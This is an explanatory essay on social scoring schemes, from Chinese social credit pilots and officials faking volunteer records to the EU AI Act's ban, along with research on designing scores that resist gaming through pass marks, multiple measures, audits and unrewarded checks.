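Residents who scored above 970 got an A, and those who scored below 600 got a D. China Daily (2010) described a man who lost 420 points for failing to repay his loans 14 times in two months, leaving him with 580 and a D. According to Shanghai Daily's *County publicly rates its residents A-D*, people with an A or B would get favourable treatment when they applied for business licences, bank loans and education. Only 24 people had a C or D, so the grades hardly distinguished between residents.

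In March the county published the first results, with names and addresses, on the front page of the local newspaper, hoping to encourage more people to take part. Journalists across China attacked the scheme, and some compared it to the "good citizen certificates" that Japanese forces issued during their occupation of the country. Few residents seemed to have heard of the scheme.

Accounts differ on what happened next. *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation* (2019) reports that the A to D grades were dropped. Knight found that the county reformed the scheme instead of closing it, removing some deductions without telling the press which ones. A similar argument broke out when Suzhou introduced a "civility score". AlgorithmWatch's *Suzhou introduced a new social scoring system* quotes Chinese internet users who objected to "classifying people based on unquantifiable standards".

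### Rongcheng's stars and flags

Rongcheng, a city in Shandong province, ran the best-known pilot. According to an article submitted to the US House of Representatives (2018), each of its 740,000 adult residents started with 1,000 points. Residents lost 5 points for a traffic ticket and gained 30 for a city-level award, such as one for a heroic act. An official said that every change required official documents. This made it harder for officials to reward friends or punish enemies, but it also meant that people earned no points for undocumented acts of kindness.

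In one Rongcheng village, a neighbour kept the records on paper. The South China Morning Post's *The complex reality of China's social credit system* describes a public board where each point earned a villager a red star and six stars made a flag. High scorers got more rice, cooking oil and cash from the village committee, and villagers lost points for littering or neglecting elderly parents. A neighbour can notice help that no document records, but may notice friends' good deeds more readily than other people's.

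In the city centre, a short drive away, few people on the street had heard of the scheme, although the government had been promoting it for seven years. People can't try to raise a score they don't know exists, so the scheme probably had little effect on them, good or bad.

National officials later restricted such pilots. In 2019 the central planning agency said cities could use personal scores to reward people but not to punish them. Central government guidance in December 2020 required penalties to have a basis in law. MERICS reported that by May 2022 cities had either ended the schemes that tried to steer behaviour beyond what the law required or made them voluntary. National guidance from March 2025 still contained no plan for a single citizen score.

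### Volunteering for the record

The most detailed evidence of the points' effects comes from a northern Chinese city that researchers call "Meritown" to protect their interviewees. Its 2019 rulebook listed 124 ways to gain points and 265 ways to lose them. Banks and the traffic police supplied some of the data, and neighbourhood and village committees reported everyday behaviour. Residents with the top grade got discounts on heating, while the police monitored those with the lowest.

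Because the city added everything into one score, a resident who lost 50 points for abusing a family member could earn them back with 300 hours of volunteering. The city also used the score to discourage people from complaining. Political acts made up a quarter of the 71 offences that immediately lowered a person's grade, and two-thirds of those acts involved petitioning the local government, which is legal. Someone could therefore get a low score for trying to help their neighbours by reporting a corrupt official.

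Volunteering was closer to cooperation, and the city promoted it heavily. From 2020, public servants had to earn points by volunteering every year to remain eligible for promotion. The city said it held more than 3,000 volunteer events a month and that about 30% of its 700,000 residents had volunteered, for a total of more than six million hours. That would be about 29 hours per volunteer.

Chuncheng Liu spent ten months working alongside the staff of three neighbourhood and village committees, which organised many of these events. *The State's Politics of "Fake Data"* (Liu and boyd, 2026) describes how the committees produced the records. A valid event had to have more than 15 participants, last more than 90 minutes and be documented with photographs. Most recorded events took place, but they were usually too short and few had enough people. Staff exaggerated the numbers, reused old pictures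 and asked passers-by, and sometimes Liu, to join the group photograph. In November 2021 one committee found an app that could remove objects from pictures. Instead of organising volunteers to clear up some rubbish, the staff erased it from the photograph and submitted the result as proof of a clean-up by volunteers.

Their supervisors knew about this. A township official arrived to check an event, found that everyone had left, and told the committee to "fake something that is more convincing!" She also said she had persuaded her superiors to inspect two committees a month instead of five.

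The padded records are gaming, but the scheme also diverted effort. When provincial inspectors asked for sign-in sheets that the city had never required, staff spent weeks forging five years' worth of signatures, mostly for events that had really happened. They could have spent that time helping residents. The faking damaged trust within the government because officials who had faked their own figures began to doubt everyone else's.

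The pressure in these accounts came mainly from quotas on officials, not from residents seeking discounts. According to *Metricocracy* (Liu, 2025), the scheme survived because it helped officials' careers, even though staff and citizens privately thought it was futile. Studies of residents' behaviour alone would miss most of this pressure.

A second field study suggests that the scores were also a poor guide to who helped most. *Moral Digital Governance on the Ground* analyses 2.36 million records of participation in a scheme in "Longshan", also in northern China, from 2019 to 2023. Most residents took part only occasionally. The highest scorers were *dama*, older women with plenty of free time and good connections to the people who ran the scheme. Some street cleaners and maintenance workers volunteered repeatedly but still had scores near zero, mainly because they lacked those connections.

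### Approval and trust

Genia Kostka surveyed 2,209 Chinese internet users in 2018, and about 80% approved of social credit systems. But most knew the commercial versions, and only about 7% realised that they themselves were part of a government scheme. People may also hesitate to criticise the government in a survey. *Global AI Ethics* (2019) points out that few accounts come from people on the blacklists.

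Approval of social credit also depends on what people have heard about it. In a 2022 study, Xu Xu, Kostka and Xun Cao told Chinese university students that the state could use social credit for repression, and the students' support fell. This suggests that some of the approval in earlier surveys came from people who knew only about the benefits.

In a laboratory experiment published in 2024, Carmen Loefflad and colleagues tested whether a social score could make people treat one another fairly. Members of small communities received scores for how they dealt with one another. When the system was transparent, people trusted one another more and earned more than when it was opaque, but they also treated low scorers harshly. The experiment shows that a score can support trust when it directly records how people treat one another, but a city can't observe its residents' dealings so completely.

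None of these studies measured whether people cut back on help that earned no points. The points could have crowded out goodwill, or volunteers could have met neighbours at official events and then helped them privately. To find out, researchers would need to ask people in similar neighbourhoods, before and after a scheme began, how often a neighbour had lent them something or looked after a child. Asking the people who received help would avoid relying on reports from those who wanted credit for giving it.

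### What the European Union banned

The EU's AI Act prohibits some kinds of social scoring by companies as well as governments. Social scoring here means using an AI system to evaluate or classify people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or on known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics. The Act bans such scoring only if it leads to worse treatment in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to worse treatment that is "unjustified or disproportionate" to the person's behaviour.

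*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* gives examples of both conditions. A tax authority would meet the first if it used people's social habits to choose whose tax returns to inspect. A city would meet the second if it withdrew benefits from residents whom an AI system rated untrustworthy for things like late library books or "insufficient volunteering".

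The ban still applies when a person makes the final decision, if the AI score played a sufficiently important part in that decision. Rewards can also break the ban, because giving some people priority for housing, for example, means treating others less favourably.

Many scores remain lawful. A bank may use AI to judge a borrower by income and debts, and an insurer may set prices based on how a customer drives, if the data are relevant and the consequences proportionate. Passengers' ratings of drivers are normally outside the ban too, unless an AI system combines them with other information to score people in a prohibited way. AI credit scoring usually counts as high-risk, so it will have to meet the same postponed rules as software that evaluates workers.

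The ban might not cover some of the Chinese schemes people associate with it. The village in Rongcheng used no AI, as MIT Technology Review's *China's social credit system isn't as Orwellian as it sounds* points out. The Act also generally excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so a city that applied Meritown's 389 rules with an ordinary program could argue that the ban didn't apply. Data protection and discrimination law could still stop the scheme.

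The ban took effect in February 2025, but enforcement began only on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Governments were slow to prepare. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that by March only eight of the 27 member states were on the Commission's list of national contact points. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, published that month, found no announced enforcement action over social scoring.

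### Unfair scores and gamed scores

The ban is mainly about fairness. One of the Commission's examples resembles a scandal in the Netherlands, where the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. In the example, an AI system uses factors such as low income and dual nationality to flag families as suspicious, and many fall into debt when they lose their benefits. The system would be just as unfair if the families did not know about it. They do not distort the score by trying to improve it, and they could hardly change their nationality to do so.

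A score can also be easy to game without being unfair enough to ban. The table applies both tests to four cases.

| Score | Does the ban cover it? | Can people game it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI trustworthiness score that costs residents benefits if they volunteer too little | Yes | Yes, by staging volunteer work |
| AI fraud score that relies on dual nationality and leads to lost benefits | Yes | Hardly |
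| Village points on paper, rewarded with rice and cooking oil | No, because it uses no AI | Yes, by winning over the record-keeper |
| Passengers' ratings of drivers | Usually not | Yes, by pressing passengers for five stars |

The ban can still reduce gaming indirectly. If a city can't use volunteering records to decide who gets a loan or a flat, residents have less to gain by faking them. Keeping different parts of life separate also stops people from offsetting abuse at home with hours of volunteering. But the ban protects the people being scored, and in Meritown most of the faking came from officials who had to meet quotas. A European city that set its own staff a quota of volunteer events could get the same doctored photographs without scoring any residents.

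## Designing a score for people who will respond to it

A ban can stop a city from using the worst scores, but employers, schools and websites will keep using lawful ones, and people will keep adjusting to them. Designers can use strategic classification to try to allow for that adjustment in advance. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues set out the standard model in *Strategic Classification* (2015).

### A game in two steps

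The scorer first publishes a rule for accepting people. Each person then sees the rule and can change what the scorer will observe, but does so only if acceptance is worth more to them than the effort or money the change takes. The scorer wants to accept those who deserved it before anyone changed anything, so it has to anticipate these changes when choosing the rule.

In an example from Hardt and colleagues, a school learns that children from homes with many books do better. If it admits pupils on that basis, parents can fill an attic with unread books.

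Suppose a firm scores its staff from 1 to 10 on how much they help colleagues, and ten people truly deserve each score. Anyone who scores 7 or more gets a £500 bonus. Faking each point takes £200 worth of time and trouble, so faking one or two points to get the bonus is worthwhile, but faking three is not. Say 80% of people are willing to fake, and the rest never do.

With the pass mark at 7, 16 of the 20 people who deserve a 5 or 6 get a bonus by faking. The firm therefore raises the mark to 9, which nobody who deserves less than a 7 can reach, even by faking. The people who deserve a 7 or 8 can still reach it, but only by faking. Sixteen of them do, and the four who refuse lose a bonus they had earned.

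| Share willing to fake | Wrongly accepted with a pass mark of 7 | Wrongly rejected with a pass mark of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 4 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 |
| 20% | 4 | 16 |

The higher mark leads to fewer mistakes if more than half of the staff are willing to fake, but all of those mistakes affect honest people.

In *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) prove that raising the pass mark by exactly the amount people can profitably add to their scores restores the decisions the scorer would have made if nobody had responded. The proof assumes that everyone who would benefit from responding does so. In *Beyond Rational Illusion*, Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption and call the rejection of honest people "over-defense". In their model, people dread losses more than they value equal gains, judge results against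 their own expectations and give small chances too much weight. Some therefore don't fake when they would benefit from it, while others fake more than they need to, which can get them past even the raised mark.

### Who pays for a higher pass mark

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the social burden of a rule as the average cost that deserving people must pay to be accepted. With a pass mark of 7, the firm's 40 deserving employees spend nothing. With a mark of 9, those who deserve a 7 must spend £400 and those who deserve an 8 must spend £200, which averages £150 across all 40. The paper proves that, in its model, a scorer who gains accuracy by guarding against gaming always increases this burden.

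The burden is also unequal. Faking may cost twice as much for new employees, who have no friends in the office to trade easy questions with. Their average burden would be £300, and those who deserve a 7 would give up, because reaching 9 would cost them £800 and the bonus is only £500. The gap between new and established employees widens each time the firm raises the mark.

A group can also be at a disadvantage because its deserving members start with lower scores. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. A lender who raises the cut-off to guard against gaming therefore puts more of the extra burden on those Black borrowers. The size of the difference depends on how hard it is to raise a credit score by a point, which the researchers had to assume.

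The recommended mark is between the one that ignores gaming and the one that fully offsets it. A scorer can also raise the mark gradually, since people need time to learn how to game a new rule.

### When honest effort pays best

People can also raise a score by getting better at what it measures. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) shows when a scorer who sees only the results can make honest effort the best strategy.

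In the paper's example, a teacher grades students on a test and on homework. An hour of studying adds 2 points to each. An hour of cheating on the test adds 3 points to the test alone, and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework alone. In the table, each hour spent on an activity is assumed to add the same number of points.

| One hour spent on | Test | Homework | Grade if only the test counts | Grade if each counts for half |
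|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studying | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Cheating on the test | +3 | 0 | +3 | +1.5 |
| Copying homework | 0 | +3 | 0 | +1.5 |

Although cheating is the quickest way to raise either mark alone, studying is the quickest way to raise the combined grade whenever the test counts for between one-third and two-thirds of it.

Now suppose an hour of studying adds only 1 point to each mark. A student could get the same marks from 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, with 20 minutes to spare. No formula that rewards higher marks, whether a weighted sum or something more complicated, can then make studying the best choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, in general, such a formula can encourage honest effort only if people can't reproduce the results of that effort in less time by other means. When they can't, a simple weighted sum is enough.

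The same reasoning applies to a website that ranks restaurants. Good food improves reviews and attracts more visitors, while a bought review improves only the reviews. A ranking that counts both reviews and visitors therefore favours good food. This is hard to design because the scorer has to know how much each kind of effort, honest or not, adds to each measure.

### Knowing what causes what

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) gives the example of a software company that notices that skilled engineers contribute more to open-source projects and starts to favour applicants who contribute. If contributing builds skill, the rule will produce better engineers. If skilled people simply enjoy contributing, applicants will contribute more without getting any better. The company's past records can look the same in both cases.

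Miller and colleagues say that a rule encourages improvement if people's responses to it raise their true quality on average, and that otherwise it encourages gaming. They prove that anyone with a reliable method for finding rules that encourage improvement could also use it to discover which features cause which. Finding such rules is therefore at least as hard as discovering causes, and better prediction alone isn't enough to find them.

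A measure that is a result of cooperation, but not a cause of it, can still work if the easiest way to raise it is to cooperate. Thanks from colleagues don't make anybody helpful, but if it's hard to get thanks without helping, rewarding thanks will encourage help.

### Newer models and what they assume

Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, study a ladder of tests, in which people move up when they pass and down when they fail. Faking is cheaper than improving, but a person who fakes a point has to fake it again next time, while some real improvement lasts. Honest effort can pay only if

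(1 − βγ) × c⁺ < c⁻

Here c⁺ is the effort needed to improve by a point and c⁻ is the effort needed to fake one. β is how much people value next period's rewards compared with today's, and γ is the share of an improvement that lasts until then. Suppose improving takes 10 units of effort and faking takes 4. If β and γ are both 0.9, the left side is 1.9, and a well-designed ladder can make improving more worthwhile than faking. If γ is only 0.3, the left side is 7.3, and no ladder can do this.

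The steps also need to be the right size. In the simplest version of the model, which has two levels, people fake part of the way if the bar is very low, and fake or give up if it is very high. The model suits skills, such as explaining things clearly, better than generosity, because giving a colleague an afternoon last month doesn't make it easier to give one this month.

Shrivastava and colleagues also consider people who truly improve, and find that the best pass mark is then no higher than the one that fully offsets gaming. But they assume that people who raise their score to a given level become as likely to succeed as those already there, which isn't true in the case of the unread books.

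*Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends Kleinberg and Raghavan's approach to people who don't fully know the rule or what causes what. It assumes they put in enough effort to have a reasonably high chance of passing. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) had modelled people who misjudge how much each factor counts, and its user studies supported the idea that real people misjudge in this way when they respond.

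*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) considers people who report their own chances of success. Suppose a client wants only contractors with at least a 60% chance of finishing on time, and bases part of their pay on how accurately they state that chance. If the client accepts anyone who reports 60%, contractors just below that will exaggerate to get the job. The solution is to require a higher reported chance, perhaps 80%, chosen so that a contractor whose true chance is 60% would lose as much pay by exaggerating that far as the job is worth to them. This selects the right people, but the client has to know what the job is worth to contractors and how much they lose by exaggerating.

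### A field experiment in Kenya

People may differ widely in how easily they can game a score. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, measured this with 1,557 people in Kenya, where many lenders judge borrowers by how they use their phones. Participants installed an app that recorded their phone use but not the content of calls or messages. The researchers first recorded some weeks without rewards, then paid people to change particular habits, such as sending more texts, to learn how easily each habit could be faked.

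In the last stage, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if their phone use led it to classify them as, for example, high earners. It scored some people with a standard rule and others with a rule designed to account for gaming. When the researchers revealed how the rules worked, the performance of the standard rules fell by 23% on average, compared with about 8% for the rules that accounted for gaming.

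This is good evidence that a scorer can publish a rule without making it useless. But the rules weren't very accurate to begin with, because phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in income. The experiment also didn't measure cooperation.

Two of its findings still matter for scoring cooperation. People found it harder to fake incoming calls and texts than outgoing ones, presumably because incoming ones depend on someone else. A count of help reported by those who received it should have the same advantage, at least until friends agree to report help from each other. Gaming was 2.5 times easier for someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability than for someone at the 10th, so raising the pass mark by the same amount for everyone can't correctly offset each person's gaming.

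### Several measures at once

Scoring people on several measures works when honest effort raises all of them and each trick raises only one. Manheim warns that extra measures add little if the same trick works on all of them. Testing students in more subjects, for example, doesn't help if they cheat on every test.

Washington, D.C.'s teacher ratings combined several measures. Teachers threatened with dismissal under these ratings improved their students' results without losing points for supporting the school community, but nobody compared them with teachers who faced a single measure.

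Adding measures together also lets people offset a low score on one with a high score on another. In Meritown, for example, residents could make up for abuse at home by volunteering. A scorer can prevent this by requiring a minimum on each measure. But too many measures can leave people unsure what to work on.

### Secret or changing criteria

People can't aim at a measure they don't know about. A scorer can keep the rule secret, choose the measures after the work is done, or draw the weights at random. In the Kenyan experiment, revealing a standard rule reduced its performance by almost a quarter, which gives an idea of how much secrecy can help.

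Secret scoring rules leak, though, and people can work them out by watching who gets accepted. Milli and colleagues mention romance authors who used private chat groups to share ways of gaming Amazon's book recommendations. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that secrecy then favours insiders. It also keeps honest people from learning what to improve, as happened to agents in British call centres.

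Changing the rule whenever people learn to game it may not help for long. In Björkegren and colleagues' simulations, a scorer who kept updating the rule sometimes never reached a stable one. Manheim adds that choosing the measures afterwards lets whoever chooses them show favouritism.

### Random audits

An audit checks some records closely and penalises false ones. To deter someone who cares only about money, the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty must exceed the gain from faking. If faking brings a gain of 10 and the chance of detection is 5%, then

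0.05 × penalty > 10

so the penalty must be above 200. Someone who fakes every week will get away with it for about 20 weeks on average, and will have gained about 200 by then. If the chance of detection rises to 20%, a penalty above 50 is enough. The chance that matters is the chance of being caught, so an auditor who checks one record in ten and misses half of the false ones provides only 5%.

Few employers can fine someone 20 times what they gained, and a penalty that harsh does serious harm when the auditor makes a mistake. Checking more records, especially those with unusually high scores, is often better.

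Benjamin Olken tested audits on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia and published the results in 2007. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, but project officials gave more jobs to their relatives, which auditors found harder to object to. In Chile, Andrés González Lira and Mushfiq Mobarak found that inspections of vendors who sold illegal fish worked less well on a predictable schedule, because the vendors learned how to get around them.

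Audits do nothing about effort diversion, because the counted work is real.

### Weaker rewards

A smaller reward gives people less reason to fake cooperation or neglect other work. In the ten-hour example, the smallest bonus did little damage. Laboratory contests suggest that narrowing the gap between winners' and losers' pay reduces sabotage but also reduces effort.

Very small rewards can be worse than none, as they were for the students promised a tenth of a shekel per answer. People also gamed Amazon's AI leaderboard, even though it offered no official reward.

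Another way to limit the reward is to set a modest pass mark and give nothing extra for scoring above it. This removes the reason to chase extreme scores, but it gives people just below the mark a strong reason to gain the last few points. Thomas Dee and colleagues found that teachers in New York who graded their own schools' exams often raised scores that fell just short of a cut-off.

### Measuring only to learn

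An organisation can collect a score to find out what works and attach no reward to it. Adding a reward later can inflate the score. The freelance website's private ratings began to rise compared with the written comments once the website published workers' averages. This is weaker evidence than an experiment because the website made the change for everyone at once, but the timing is hard to explain otherwise.

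A measure of this kind can't motivate anyone directly, and it works only if people believe it won't affect them. Managers who can see individual results may use them anyway. It is safer to have someone outside the firm collect the answers and report only totals for large groups. Even then, the totals shouldn't be published as a ranking, since at the fruit farm a chart of team productivity led teams to break up before any prize depended on it.

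### Human judgement

A person who knows the work can recognise an empty answer or give credit for help that no system recorded. People can also keep a flawed score from deciding the outcome alone. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports an experiment in selective college admissions that randomised which of two algorithms' scores admissions officers saw. The algorithms often disagreed about an applicant, but the decisions were largely the same either way, apparently because officers treated the score as one piece of evidence among many.

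That is reassuring about arbitrary differences between algorithms, but the experiment didn't test whether officers can spot applicants who game their applications. Human judges' own interests can also bias their scores. Students competing for a prize undercounted their rivals' envelopes, and the organisers in Longshan gave high scores to people with good connections. A judge should have nothing to gain from the result, and a second judge should sometimes score the same case without seeing the first score.

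### Noticing trouble early

Before launching a score, a firm can ask some of its staff to work out how they would cheat. Manheim calls this "pre-gaming". It will catch the obvious tricks, but people will find others, so the firm also needs a second measure of cooperation that carries no reward.

The firm with the shared channel could ask a random sample of employees every three months whether a colleague had helped them in any useful way in the past week. The survey should start before the bonus does, to provide a comparison like the weeks without rewards in Kenya. Its results should also be hard to raise with the tricks that raise the count. Facebook lacked such a check when it judged repairs to its interaction metric by their effect on that same metric.

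| Answers in the channel | Employees who report useful help | Likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise | Rise | The bonus is drawing out more help | Keep both measures |
| Rise | No change | People are gaming the count | Read a random sample of answers |
| Rise | Fall | Effort diversion or crowding out | Suspend the bonus in some teams and see whether help recovers |

These explanations are only starting points, since a busy season or redundancies could also make people help less. The firm can check by introducing the bonus in a randomly chosen half of its offices and comparing them with the rest.

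The survey also has to be large enough. If 60% of 200 employees report useful help one quarter and 55% do the next, the fall could easily be chance. A fall to 45% would be hard to explain that way. The firm can also use the survey to ask people who helped them. If people used to name the top answerers but no longer do, the count has stopped being informative, even if the total amount of help hasn't changed.

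Kentucky's schools are a clear example of two measures drifting apart. In the early 1990s the state rewarded and penalised schools according to their scores on a new state test. Fourth-grade reading scores on that test rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation in two years. Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron reported in 1998 that Kentucky's scores on a national test, which carried no rewards for schools, had not risen. The state test may have covered some material that the national one didn't, but a difference that large meant most of the apparent progress in reading was not real.

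A firm should decide in advance how large a gap would make it suspend the bonus. The managers who introduced the bonus will probably be judged by the count, so they will have reasons to explain the gap away. They may also be tempted to tie pay to the survey, and the firm would then need a new unrewarded measure to check it.
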